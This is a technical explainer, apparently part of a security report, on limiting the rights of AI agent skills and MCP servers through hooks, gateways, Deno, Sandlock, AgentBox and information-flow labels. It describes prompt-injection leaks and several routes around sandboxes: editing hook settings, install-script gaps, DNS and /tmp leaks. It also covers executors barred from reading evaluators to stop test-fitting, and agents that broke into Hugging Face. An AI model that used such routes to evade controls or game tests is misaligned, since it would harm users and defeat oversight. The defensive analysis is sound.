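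SkillGuard still refuses unlisted actions, but each source of entries can add to the rights that take effect. Manifests can grant rights beyond the workspace defaults, whereas the operator's policy in the formula sets an upper limit.

One skill's entry can therefore apparently authorise another skill's action. Suppose the converter contains a disguised backup script like the one SkillGuard blocked in the Word skill, whose manifest didn't list posting data. If the agent has also loaded the publisher, the session contains an entry for posting data. Unless the publisher's author limited that entry to the team's public site, it matches the script's upload to another host.

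In ordinary use, SkillGuard would still prompt the user, but the request would look normal because the user knows that the publisher posts data. If the user has already approved posting for the whole session, SkillGuard might not prompt again.

Each entry has a source field that can hold a skill's name, so SkillGuard records the information it would need to keep the skills apart. But the published rule for allowing an action doesn't compare that field with the skill behind the action. Pan and colleagues write elsewhere that SkillGuard verifies whether the skill has the right permissions, and their code may be stricter than the rule. Their experiments used individual skills, so they didn't test what happens when several skills run together.

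How SkillGuard settles conflicts between entries is also unclear. Each entry can carry a priority number for this purpose, but Pan and colleagues don't explain how the numbers work. Skill authors can set priorities in their own manifests, so if the highest number wins, an author could give an "allow" entry a higher number than the operator's denial. Pan and colleagues do state that SkillGuard blocks a shell command when a deny policy applies. Giving denials precedence for every action would resolve these conflicts without priority numbers.

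The documentation session comes out very differently depending on how the supervisor combines the three components' rights:

| Method | Rights available by default | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only common rights, as in SIGIL | None | The user has to approve every useful action |
| Pool all entries, as in SkillGuard | All three components' rights, with prompts for dangerous ones | One component can benefit from another's entry |
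| Keep a separate set for each component | Each component's own effective rights | The supervisor has to know which component is acting |

Separate sets of rights work well for a local MCP server or a script with its own process, because the supervisor started the process and can match it to its component. With a text-only skill, the supervisor receives only a tool call from the agent. If the agent has read the fetcher's page, the converter's instructions and the publisher's instructions before it calls the upload tool, the supervisor cannot reliably determine which of the three led to the call.

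## What stops a component from going beyond its rights?

Effective rights limit a component only if something checks each action against them. If the converter has no network right and its script tries to open a connection, some part of the system, called the enforcement point, has to catch and refuse the attempt. An enforcement point can be as weak as a sentence in the model's context or as strong as a separate virtual machine. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to get around. Several rows mention the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file or a connection.

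| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Nothing by itself; the model may or may not comply | Anything a script or server does on its own | The model, after it has read untrusted text |
| Check in the component's own process | Calls that pass through the checking code | Direct requests to the kernel | All the code in that process |
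| Hook before a tool call | The tool's name and inputs | What a program does once it is running | The host, the hook and the hook's settings file |
| Gateway in front of MCP servers | Messages between agent and server | The server's own actions, and tools that don't use the gateway | The gateway |
| Language runtime | Files, connections and programs that the code requests | Child processes and native libraries | The runtime |
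| Operating-system limits | File access and connections of every process inside | Misuse of allowed files and hosts | The kernel and the program that sets the limits |
| Container | The same, with the rest of the machine's files out of sight | Misuse of allowed files and hosts | The kernel and the container software |
| Virtual machine | Whatever crosses the machine's boundary | Misuse of whatever the operator shares with it | The virtualization software |

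The mechanisms in the lower rows are harder to bypass, but they have less information about what an action means. A hook can read the recipient of an email before the agent sends it, whereas the kernel handles only an encrypted connection to the usual mail server. An operator who wants controls that are hard to bypass and also take an action's meaning into account needs mechanisms from more than one row.

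### Instructions to the model and checks in the same process

An operator can easily write "the converter may not use the network" into the agent's context, and a model will often comply, but the instruction is not a reliable restriction. Prompt injection targets the model itself, and *AgentBound* notes that attackers can manipulate even recent, safety-trained models into ignoring their rules. The instruction also doesn't restrict a script that the agent has already started, because the script runs without any check by the model.

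A check inside the component's own process is firmer because ordinary code applies it the same way each time. But it only works if the component calls the function that contains it. Hostile code can call the kernel directly or alter the check in memory, which is why OpenClaw's in-process plugins are so hard to restrict. These checks still catch accidental violations.

### SkillGuard's hooks

SkillGuard puts the check in the host, at the moment before a tool runs. Pan and colleagues built it entirely from hooks, so it works with any agent that offers them, without changes to the agent's own code. The operator adds one command to the agent's hook settings, and from then on a session goes like this:

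1. When the session starts, a hook creates the record of permissions.
2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the entries from the skill's manifest.
3. Before each tool call, the host passes the tool's name and inputs to SkillGuard, which looks up the corresponding right in a table. Each agent needs its own table because agents give the same tool different names.
4. SkillGuard compares the right and the inputs with the record, then allows the call, blocks it or prompts the user.
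5. If the call is a shell command that has passed so far, the second, read-only model infers the narrower rights it needs, and SkillGuard checks those too before the command can run.

The second model is necessary because a hook receives only the command line. If the agent runs the converter's script with `sh convert.sh`, the model has to open the file to find out what the script does.

The model only predicts what a script will do. Once SkillGuard allows the command, the script can do anything the user's account can, regardless of the prediction, unless another limit is in place. If a script downloads more code and runs it, the model sees only the download, and it can read little of a compiled program. The model also reads text that the attacker wrote, so a misleading comment might sway it, although its read-only access limits the harm it could do itself.

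Hooks have the same limitation with MCP servers. SkillGuard can check the agent's call to a server, but the server runs as a separate process, so its own file reads and connections never pass through a hook.

The hook's settings also need protection, because an agent that can edit the settings file can remove SkillGuard from it. An attacker might hide an instruction to do this on a web page. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking the agent from writing to any of its own configuration files, even those in its working folder. Under this advice, the agent can't edit the file even with a user's approval, so a person has to make any changes by hand.

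### A gateway between the agent and its servers

A gateway is a program that passes messages between an agent and its MCP servers and can refuse or alter them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) proposes one that holds a list of permitted tools for each role in an organisation. The gateway can also mask personal data in a server's replies and stop the agent from sending keys to a tool.

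The list matters because servers often offer far more tools than a user needs. Errico and colleagues report that GitHub's official server exposes over 90 tools, including ones that delete files. Most hosts also accept new tools automatically. Like Enclawed, a gateway with a closed list would refuse any call to an unlisted tool. It would also return a message that the tool is unavailable and notify an administrator, who could then review the tool.

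A gateway can't control what the server does with a permitted call. In September 2025, somebody changed an unofficial server for the email service Postmark so that it added a hidden recipient to every message it sent. The request and reply passing through a gateway would have looked normal. As with the email skill that forwarded the user's inbox, a limit on hosts would probably not have helped, and only a check on the recipients would have caught the change.

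A gateway also cannot stop a local server from reading the user's login keys, so Errico and colleagues require every server to run in a container or virtual machine as well. The three work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which have a commercial interest in security controls. They give no measurements of what a gateway costs.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building identity checks, policy checks and logs into the protocol, so that they don't depend on each organisation's gateway. The risks it lists include chains of low-risk tools that together do something harmful while avoiding the policy checks. In the documentation pipeline, reading a private file and then publishing it would be such a chain.

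### Deno and the limits of a language runtime

A language runtime is the program that executes code written in a particular language, so it can check what the code asks for. Deno, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript, starts programs without access to files, the network, environment variables or other programs. The operator adds rights on the command line. The documentation fetcher would need one:

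```
deno run --no-prompt --allow-net=docs.example.org fetcher.ts
```

If the fetcher tries to read a file, Deno refuses and the code receives an error. In a terminal, Deno pauses to ask the user for permission unless it runs with `--no-prompt`, so that option matters for an unattended agent. Denials override grants. A program can also give up rights it no longer needs, for example after reading its settings at startup.

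In Deno, all code on one thread has the same rights. If the team loaded the fetcher, converter and publisher as three modules of one program, the converter could use the fetcher's connection. To have different rights, they would have to run as separate processes or in separate workers, which are threads that can start with fewer permissions.

The converter is a harder case because it has to run Pandoc:

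```
deno run --no-prompt --allow-read=./project --allow-run=pandoc converter.ts
```

The read limit applies only to the converter's own code. Pandoc is a separate program that Deno doesn't control, so it can read any file the user can and contact any host. Deno's documentation advises treating permission to run programs as equivalent to full access when deciding whether to trust code. Permission to run Deno itself is especially dangerous, since a script could start a second copy with every restriction switched off. If the converter could also write to the folder that contains Pandoc, it could replace Pandoc with its own program.

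A component can also bypass Deno's permissions through a native library. Deno checks permissions in its JavaScript layer, and the machine code in a native library can make requests to the kernel without passing through that layer. Deno therefore works well for the fetcher, but it is a poor fit for the converter unless a layer beneath it confines Pandoc. Deno's documentation recommends adding operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines when running untrusted code.

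### Limits that child processes inherit

NVIDIA's main reason for enforcing limits in the operating system is that an application can inspect a command before running it but can't control what happens once the command has started. Attackers exploit this by using an approved program to start a forbidden one. Operating-system limits, such as those of Seatbelt on macOS, apply to every process in the sandbox, however it was started.

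This makes the right to run programs much less dangerous. Suppose the converter can read the project folder and run Pandoc but has no network access. It starts Pandoc with a web address as the input file. A hook that allows commands beginning with "pandoc" would let this through. Under operating-system limits, Pandoc inherits the converter's lack of network access, so the connection fails. If Pandoc starts a filter that starts a shell, the shell has no network access either. The operator no longer has to predict everything Pandoc can do, because no descendant of the converter can do more than the converter.

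NVIDIA concludes that sandbox limits should make lists of allowed and forbidden commands largely redundant, though the lists can still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

A confined process passes its limits to the processes it starts, but not to a program outside the sandbox that later acts on what it left behind. A component that can write to `.zshrc` in the user's home folder can add a command there, and the command will run without those limits when the user next opens a terminal. It could also put a doctored copy of `python` in a folder that holds the user's programs. Agents add to this problem because hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. Someone who adds a harmful hook to a project's settings can affect everyone who downloads the project.

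NVIDIA's three mandatory controls address these routes:

- Components may connect only to known-good places.
- The operating system blocks writes outside the working folder.
- The agent can't change configuration files anywhere.

The guidance recommends blocking reads outside the working folder but does not require it. This makes some sense for a coding agent whose network is closed, since a stolen secret can't be sent out. But the documentation pipeline's publisher is allowed to put text on a public site, and the contents of any file the agent can read might end up there. This team should therefore treat limits on reading as mandatory too.

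### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is an open-source sandbox that confines a single command on Linux without administrator rights or a container. It divides the work between the kernel and a small supervisor process. The kernel enforces rules that can be settled before the command starts, such as which folders it may read. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the command does while running, such as which address it is trying to contact.

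The steps come in a fixed order:

1. Sandlock creates a child process, which will later become the confined command.
2. The child gives up rights through Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts files, network ports and some communication with other processes.
3. The child installs a filter called seccomp-bpf, which sorts its system calls (its requests to the kernel). The kernel refuses some, carries out others and pauses a few until the supervisor responds.
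4. The child waits until the supervisor is ready.
5. Only then does the child start the requested command, so no third-party code runs before the limits are in force.

Linux passes Landlock rules and seccomp filters on to every child process, and a process can add restrictions but not remove them.

A program can sometimes change what a paused system call will do after the supervisor has checked it. For example, a program requests a connection by pointing to the place in its memory that holds the address. If the supervisor reads an allowed address there and tells the kernel to proceed, another thread could swap in a different address before the kernel reads it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address once, checking the copy and opening the connection itself from that copy. Before the operator's own code inspects the arguments of a new program, Sandlock freezes every process that could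 change them, and it refuses to start the program if it can't.

Sandlock looks up host names once, at the start of a run, and keeps those addresses throughout, so an attacker can't later point an allowed name at a new machine. Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards such as `*.example.org` because it needs definite addresses to check.

Allowing access to an address can still be too broad, because several sites often share one address and a single service can hold data from many customers. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method, host and path, so the fetcher could be allowed to download pages under `/manual/` but not upload anything. For encrypted connections, this works only if the fetcher accepts the sandbox's certificate authority, because Sandlock's proxy has to decrypt the request to read it. Otherwise, Sandlock can restrict only the address and port.

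The operator can also connect a small program that tightens the limits while a command runs. For example, an installation step may need the network but the tests that follow may not, so the program can withdraw network access when it detects that the tests have started. Wang and Zheng warn against blocking tools by name, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool. They treat a name as a signal to tighten the limits, which the kernel and supervisor then enforce.

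Sandlock's security depends on the kernel, its own supervisor and the agent program that uses it. It needs Linux 6.12 or later, so macOS and Windows users can run it only in a Linux virtual machine. Its limits on memory and the number of processes rely on intercepting system calls, so Wang and Zheng recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource controls, against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

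### AgentBox

AgentBox, the enforcement program in *AgentBound*, runs each MCP server in its own Docker container. A container is a group of processes with a separate view of the machine's files and network, though it shares the host's kernel. AgentBox turns the rights that the user has approved into container settings:

| Right | How AgentBox enforces it | In the documentation pipeline |
|---|---|---|
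| Files | Mounts, which make a chosen folder appear inside the container | The converter gets the project folder, read-only |
| Environment variables | Only the approved variables exist in the container | The publisher gets one upload key |
| Network | A firewall, set through the Linux tool iptables, that allows listed addresses | The fetcher can reach the documentation site |

The user's login keys aren't mounted in the container, so a script running there can't open them, whatever account it runs under. The server needs no changes. Programs that the server starts stay in the same container and are subject to the same limits. This partly makes up for AgentBound's inability to restrict the right to run commands to a single program.

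The firewall takes the most work to set up. When the container starts, a setup program installs the server's package from npm or PyPI, the public package collections for JavaScript and Python. It then looks up the IP addresses of the allowed hosts, adds a firewall rule for each and blocks all other traffic. Bühler and colleagues chose this over filtering by host name because that would add too much overhead on a single user's machine.

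### What AgentBox's start-up order leaves open

Installing a package can run the package's code. npm packages may include scripts that run during installation, and some Python packages run their own build code. AgentBox installs packages while the network is still open. Docker attaches mounts and environment variables when it creates the container, so they would normally be present when this code runs.

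Suppose the converter's author hides an upload in the installation script. The user has granted the converter read access to the project folder but no network access. These permissions are correct, but the firewall starts blocking the network only after installation, so the script can first read the project and send it anywhere. A dishonest publisher could send away the upload key in the same way.

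A package can exploit the gap if it is malicious from the start or an attacker has taken it over. The gap doesn't help an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page, because the firewall is already running when the fetcher downloads the page. An operator could close the gap by installing the package in a temporary container with no project files or secrets, saving the result, and starting the real container from that copy with the firewall already in place.

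The setup program also needs permission to change the firewall. It has to give up that permission before it starts the server, because otherwise the server could delete the rules.

Because host names are looked up only once, at startup, an attacker who later gains control of a name can't redirect the traffic, as in Sandlock. But if the documentation site moves to a new IP address during a long session, the fetcher will fail until somebody restarts it. The firewall also lets through every site that shares the allowed IP address, and sites behind the same delivery network often share one. The user approves an exact web address, but the firewall rule covers the whole machine, so a grant for one section of a site becomes a grant for all of it.

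DNS lookups can leak data too. An attacker who runs the name server for a domain receives every query for names in it, so a component could leak a password by including it in a name it looks up. NVIDIA recommends letting sandboxed processes use only designated, trusted servers for lookups.

### When a virtual machine is worth it

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the host's kernel or in Docker can escape from a container. Bühler and colleagues say AgentBound has to trust both, and they suggest adding AppArmor or SELinux, which restrict what Linux programs may do even when other protections fail. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't immediately expose the host. NVIDIA recommends using a separate kernel where possible, and Wang and Zheng say that a microVM, a small virtual machine built to start quickly, remains the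 right choice when mutually hostile users share a computer.

Stronger isolation doesn't fix overly broad permissions. If the operator shares the whole home folder with a virtual machine and gives it open network access, the components inside can upload the user's keys without any exploit. The malicious skills found so far mostly rely on access that users already have, as ClawHavoc did, and few would need a kernel exploit. For a team on its own laptops, sharing only the necessary folders and allowing connections to a short list of hosts probably protects more than adding a second kernel. A company that runs components from many customers on one machine should use both.

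### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a check returns no answer, and nobody has planned for that. *CVE-2026-41377 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes such a case in OpenClaw. In versions before 2026.3.31, OpenClaw scanned plugins during installation, but if a scan failed, the operator saw a warning and could continue installing.

A scan can find nothing, find something suspicious, or crash. A common mistake is to refuse only when the result is "suspicious", which treats a crash as a pass. Such a system fails open, and an attacker who can't fool the scanner may only need to crash it, perhaps with a file it can't read. Code that refuses unless the result is "clean" fails closed, because a crash also leads to refusal.

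OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw as low severity in GitHub's *GHSA-CWQ8-6F96-G3Q4* (2026), because the operator still had to choose an untrusted package and the failure was visible. The security company VulnCheck scored it 5.1 out of 10 (medium). MITRE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) includes a 29 April assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation. The maintainers' rating seems fair for a single careful user, but less fair for an automated installation, where nobody reads the warning.

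Sandlock fails closed at startup. If the kernel is too old to enforce all its rules, Sandlock exits instead of applying a weaker set. Deno also fails closed when it uses a permission broker, an optional outside program that answers every permission request in place of the command-line options. If Deno can't connect to the broker, or a reply is malformed or out of order, it ends the process immediately.

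If the team's broker crashes, every component that depends on it stops, and Deno warns operators to make sure the broker is resilient before enabling it. An operator whose work keeps stopping will be tempted to turn off the permission check. A refusal that includes the cause, like the "tool unavailable" message that Errico and colleagues want a gateway to return, makes it easier to repair the check than to remove it.

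### What enforcement costs

| System | Added delay at start | Added cost while running |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Not measured separately | 24.7% more tokens on average; run times from 43% shorter to 92% longer |
| AgentBox | 89 to 321 ms on macOS, 181 to 433 ms on Debian Linux | 0.6 ms per operation on macOS, 0.29 ms on Debian |
| Sandlock | About 5 ms | No measurable loss in a database test; about 0.035 ms per small network exchange when the supervisor checks it |

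The AgentBox start-up figures are the differences between sandboxed and ordinary start times for five servers, each averaged over five runs. Bühler and colleagues summarise them as roughly 150 to 300 ms on macOS and up to 400 ms on Debian, though their individual results vary slightly more widely. They excluded the time needed to download and install packages, so a start that includes installation will take longer. To measure the overhead while running, they repeated four operations 1,000 times: reading a variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching a web page.

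An MCP server usually starts once per session, so a startup delay of under half a second hardly matters next to the seconds a model takes to respond. The delay matters more for skills that run many short commands. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent may start dozens of programs a minute. At 300 ms each, starting containers for 30 commands would take nine seconds, while Sandlock would add about 0.15 seconds. In their test, a trivial command took about 6 ms in Sandlock and about 44 times as long in Docker.

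The Redis database handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. That test used Sandlock's default static rules, which the kernel enforces on its own. The documentation fetcher needs a rule for a particular host, which sends its traffic through the supervisor. With traffic routed this way, a small exchange of messages took 0.055 ms instead of 0.020 ms. Both times are tiny compared with a web request that takes a tenth of a second, but the extra time would add up in a program that exchanges millions of small messages. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock, and the paper calls the evaluation preliminary. All the measurements come from one computer.

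SkillGuard adds more overhead because it uses a model as part of the check. Average token use per run rose from 681,000 to 844,000 for Codex and from 266,000 to 285,000 for Claude Code. Run times are harder to interpret because they depend on how each agent reacts to a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, so its run time fell from 338 seconds to 193. Codex and Gemini CLI tended to try again another way, so their run times rose from 190 seconds to 365 and from 258 to 343, respectively.

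These times include runs in which Pan and colleagues had planted an attack, so they partly measure how an agent reacts to a refusal. In one run without SkillGuard, the agent spent 1,184 seconds following a planted instruction to invent a project history. With SkillGuard, it reported that the project had no history and finished in 80 seconds. A team with no malicious components would not save time this way but would still use the extra tokens.

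## How are rights divided between pipeline stages?

An agent can leak a private file without exceeding its permissions, because it can combine the rights it holds. The documentation agent has to download web pages, read the project folder and publish the result. A single sandbox around the whole agent has to permit all three, so an instruction hidden in a reference page can lead the agent to copy a private file onto the public site. If each pipeline stage has its own rights, the stage that reads private files can run without a network connection, and the stage with a connection receives only what another stage passes to it.

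### Why one sandbox can't separate these rights

Wang and Zheng base their case for separate stages on what the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A sandbox around the whole agent can't break up the combination, because ordinary tasks often need all of it. Without the network, the documentation agent can't fetch its references, and without the project folder it has nothing to document. Splitting the job changes what each process can do:

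| Process | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent in one sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetcher | Yes | None | Documentation site |
| Converter | Yes, from the fetcher | Project folder | None |
| Publisher | Yes, in the converter's output | Upload key | Team's public site |

The fetcher could leak data through its web requests, but it has no private data to leak. The converter can read the project but can send it only to the publisher. A malicious publisher could steal the upload key and the finished document, but not the rest of the project.

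### Sandlock's pipelines

Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's Linux sandbox for single commands, can also connect several commands with pipes, which are one-way kernel channels that feed one process's output to the next as input. Each stage has its own file and network rules, its own limits on memory, processor time and number of processes, and optionally its own program that tightens the rules during the run.

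In Wang and Zheng's example, one stage reads a secret table from a data folder and pipes it to a second stage, which converts it to uppercase. The second stage has no right to the folder. An attacker who took over that stage could alter the text passing through, but couldn't open any other file in the folder.

Their test of the sandbox included this separation. One stage could read a private folder, while a neighbouring stage without permission could not. All ten checks gave the results the rules required, but they covered known cases and nobody tried to break out of the sandbox.

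For the documentation pipeline, the rules could look like this:

| Stage | Files | Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | System libraries | Documentation site | None | Pages, to the converter |
| Converter | System libraries, Pandoc, project folder (read-only) | None | Pages | Document, to the publisher |
| Publisher | System libraries, upload key | Team's public site | Document | Web upload |

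The publisher no longer needs a right to read the finished document as a file, because the document arrives through the pipe.

The converter is still the weak point because it handles untrusted pages and can open any project file. The source code of Sandlock's core library, Docs.rs' *sandlock-core 0.8.2*, includes a function that connects several named stages to one consumer and identifies which stage each input came from. The team could use this function to add a small reader stage that sends selected project files to the converter, and then remove the converter's right to the folder. The reader never receives web pages, so instructions hidden in them can't influence which files it picks. The function returns the converter's output to the program that started it, and that program would then have to pass the document to the publisher.

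### Gaps between the stages

How well separate rules work depends on how the pipeline's author divides it into stages. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock enforces the separation it is given but doesn't prove that the separation makes sense. It also controls what each stage can access, but not what data passes between stages. If the project folder contains an unreleased roadmap and the converter includes it in the document, the publisher will upload it.

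Stages can also exchange data outside the pipe. Common build tools need a folder for temporary files, often `/tmp`, so Wang and Zheng grant access to such folders. If the converter can write to `/tmp` and the fetcher can read it, the converter can leave project text there for the fetcher to send out. Each stage therefore needs its own temporary folder. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had communicated through shared channels, so this risk isn't limited to deliberately malicious code.

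Settings that the author leaves out can also give a stage too many rights. According to Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), an empty list of allowed hosts blocks all outgoing connections, but most other unset fields mean "no restriction". If the upload key is in an environment variable of the program that starts the pipeline, every stage presumably receives it unless the author configures a clean environment.

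Finally, a pipeline can appear to succeed even though an earlier stage failed. Sandlock runs all stages at the same time and reports only the last one's exit status. If the converter hits its memory limit halfway through, the publisher receives half a document, may upload it, and reports success. The publisher should reject any document without an agreed end marker, or the team should start the publisher only after checking the converter's result.

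### Rights that depend on an agent's role

Stages can also be agents. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) describes EvoTrias, a system that improves a program over many rounds. In each task, an agent called a task executor writes a new version, and an evaluator scores it. The executor may not read the evaluator's code, because it could then tailor its program to the test cases. It also may not browse other tasks' results, because a separate control program decides which earlier versions each task builds on.

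A hook checks every tool call before it runs and must identify the caller. When the main agent starts an executor, the hook assigns the task number itself and records the identifier that the host gives the new agent. On later calls it looks up that identifier, so an executor can't gain rights by claiming to be working on another task. A supervisor has no such identifier to distinguish between skills that share one agent.

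Ai and colleagues reproduce the logs of two refusals, both from runs on a problem about packing circles:

| Attempted read | Rule that decided | Why the hook refused |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's script, `evaluator.py` | `no_evaluator_access` | The rule forbids task executors to read or search the evaluator's source |
| The evaluation record of task 8, by the executor of task 9 | `task_executor_read_allowlist_under_runs` | The rule allows only the executor's own folder and the versions chosen for it, which came from tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7 |

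In both cases the host dropped the call and told the executor why. The rule about task results is a small example of default-deny, because it protected task 8 without anyone having to anticipate that case. The evaluator rule works like a blocklist, so it might miss a copy of the script in another folder. For the shell, EvoTrias again uses an allowlist, so the executor may only run the evaluation command for its own task and create its own attempt folders.

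A denial overrides any approval. If no rule applies to a call, the hook leaves the decision to the host's ordinary permission settings, so it can narrow what the host allows but can't widen it. The hook also depends on those settings when something breaks, because it logs and skips a rule that crashes, and no rule runs if the whole check times out. A person would still see the call on a host that asks for approval, but the read would probably succeed on a host in full-access mode.

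The hook also checks only tool calls, so it would miss an attempt to open `evaluator.py` from inside a running program. The program the executor wrote could try this when the evaluation command runs it. Ai and colleagues partly address this by placing the evaluator in an isolated service where the benchmark allows it.

They also tested the effect of keeping the evaluator private by running three systems on a signal-processing problem with and without access to the evaluator's code, three times each. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original test cases but by only 0.009 on new cases of a different kind, where two of the three systems did worse with access. On the circle problem, which has a single fixed target, access changed the score by less than 1%. Keeping the evaluator private therefore mattered where the agent could fit its program to particular cases, although one problem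 and three runs per setting are weak evidence of the effect's size.

### When permitted rights add up to harm

Several components can together leak a secret even if each stays within its rights. For example, one component may bring in untrusted text, another may read private data, and a third may send data out. A permission system that checks each component separately will approve all three.

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes the ContextCrush case, which closely resembles the documentation example. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor for help, and the agent downloads documentation from a poisoned library. The documentation contains hidden instructions to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. The developer sees ordinary coding help. A coding agent may have good reason to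 read documentation, open project files and write GitHub issues.

The case comes from a whitepaper by Noma Security, which analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. By its count, half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and can reach sensitive data. Noma sells protection for AI agents, and the figure depends on how broadly it defined each ability.

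An academic count is far lower. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found 121 servers with a tool that brings in outside content, 149 with a tool that reads private data and 89 with a tool that can send data over the network. Only two servers had all three kinds, or about 2% of the 89. The researchers classified individual tools, whereas Noma sorted servers and skills by eight broad categories of risk, and the samples probably differ too, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. The low count is not reassuring, because if dangerous combinations rarely occur inside one server, an operator who reviews servers one by one will approve nearly all of them, and an agent that loads one of each kind will still have all three kinds of tool.

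Avoiding the trifecta also doesn't prevent every kind of damage. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" advises giving an agent at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and changing things or communicating externally. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) objects that two are enough for sabotage. In July 2025, an attacker slipped a prompt into Amazon's Q coding extension that directed the agent to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources, which requires no data leak. In the documentation pipeline, a publisher that can delete pages on the team's site is dangerous even if it never sees a private file. If the site supports it, the publisher's upload key should only allow adding pages.

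Some systems look for harmful sequences while the agent works. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can refuse an unauthorised network connection that follows access to sensitive local data, even if the component has both abilities. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* suggests a runtime monitor that would let the agent use one permission of a forbidden pair and then block the other. Such rules suit jobs in which the sequence is always suspicious. The documentation agent always reads project files and then publishes, so a rule against that sequence would stop it from working, and a rule with an exception for the team's site would let it publish the roadmap. Telling a proper upload from a leak requires knowing where the uploaded text came from.

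### How a shared context joins separated stages

In many agents, data passes between components through the model rather than through pipes. The model calls one tool, reads the result and decides what to pass to the next. The fetcher's page and the converter's text, including its extracts from the project, both enter the model's context before it writes the publisher's input.

Even if each component ran in a perfectly configured sandbox, the data would still get from the converter to the publisher. The converter may return text to the host, and the publisher may receive text from the host, so the kernel blocks neither step. The model connects the two, because its context contains both the private text and the hidden instruction, and it can copy anything in that context into its next tool call. The host can also leak data through the fetcher if the model puts a private sentence into the address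 of a page it requests from a part of the allowed site that an attacker controls.

An operator can keep the data out of the model's context by starting the whole pipeline with one tool call. According to Docs.rs, the program that starts a Sandlock pipeline never reads what passes between the stages and collects only the last stage's output. But the earlier stages write their error messages to the starting program's error output. If the host adds that output to the context, as agents often do when a command fails, the model will read any project text that the converter puts in an error message.

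A stage that needs its own model, for instance to summarise the reference pages, also needs its own context. Wang and Zheng mention designs that split the work between a model exposed to untrusted text and one that holds the sensitive rights. These designs need a mechanism to enforce the split, which Sandlock's stages can provide.

*APPA* (2026) applies the idea inside a single agent session. When the agent has to read an untrusted page, it starts a branch with a separate context, and the main session sets the form of the answer before the branch opens the page. A branch for the documentation agent might return a version number and a list of function names. Approvals don't carry over between the branch and the main session in either direction. The branch's external actions stay in a log that both share, so the agent can't use a branch to hide an action that a later check would count against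 it.

A fixed form works well for numbers and names but less well for documentation, which needs prose explanations. An answer that allows free text can also contain an instruction. The design also requires control over what enters the model's context, which a gateway that only passes messages to MCP servers can't provide.

### What tracking the origin of data adds

Besides giving each component rights that limit what it may do, a host can use information-flow control to limit where a particular piece of text may go. The host attaches a label when data enters the system, passes the label on to whatever the agent makes from that data, and compares it with the destination before a tool runs.

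*SPA* (2026) gives each value two labels. Confidentiality records how secret it is, and integrity records how far the agent may trust it. When a step combines several inputs, the result takes the strictest label of each kind:

- confidentiality of the output = the highest confidentiality among the inputs
- integrity of the output = the lowest integrity among the inputs

| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
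|---|---|---|
| Reference page | Public | Untrusted |
| Unreleased roadmap | Confidential | Trusted |
| Document made from both | Confidential | Untrusted |

If the publisher accepts only public data, the host refuses the upload even if a hidden instruction misled the model. Having a model without tools summarize the page doesn't help an attacker, because the summary is as untrusted as the page. The labels also cover decisions. If the agent publishes a notice only when the roadmap mentions a certain product, the notice reveals something about the roadmap even without quoting it, so SPA applies the roadmap's restrictions to the notice.

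*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check on who receives particular private records. Before the agent starts, the system registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. It then tracks which records the agent has come across. When the agent sends something, code outside the model checks the recipient against the permissions on those records, and an unknown recipient triggers a further decision about whether to release the data. A persuasive message can fool the model about who is asking, but it doesn't change the list of permitted recipients.

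Registering records requires knowing which ones are sensitive and which are trustworthy, and where a record is stored is a poor guide. In ForcedLeak, another of Noma's cases, an attacker used a web form to put instructions into a record in a company's own Salesforce database. An AI assistant later treated the record as authoritative and sent customer data out in an image URL. The record's label should have reflected that a stranger wrote it, because a label based on the database would have marked the attack as trusted.

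The main drawback is label creep, in which everything the agent reads can tighten the restrictions on its later work, as happened with ChainCaps. Software can track labels more finely in ordinary programs by following each variable from line to line. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* notes that this remains hard for text generated by a language model, since any word of the output might depend on any word of the context. The paper's two remedies are better isolation between contexts and controlled declassification, the deliberate relaxing of a label.

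Other systems try to be more precise about what a label affects. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data from influencing which steps the agent takes, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced a tool's sensitive inputs. A rule about the publisher's inputs could allow document text that draws on web pages but refuse any upload whose destination came from one.

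The documentation team could get much of the benefit with little tracking by letting the reader stage open only the folder of files meant for publication. No confidential project text would then enter the pipeline, and the publisher could leak only its own key. The finished document would still be untrusted, because a tampered-with reference page could introduce false instructions for the team's readers, so somebody should read it before it is published.

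## What happens when a component changes after approval?

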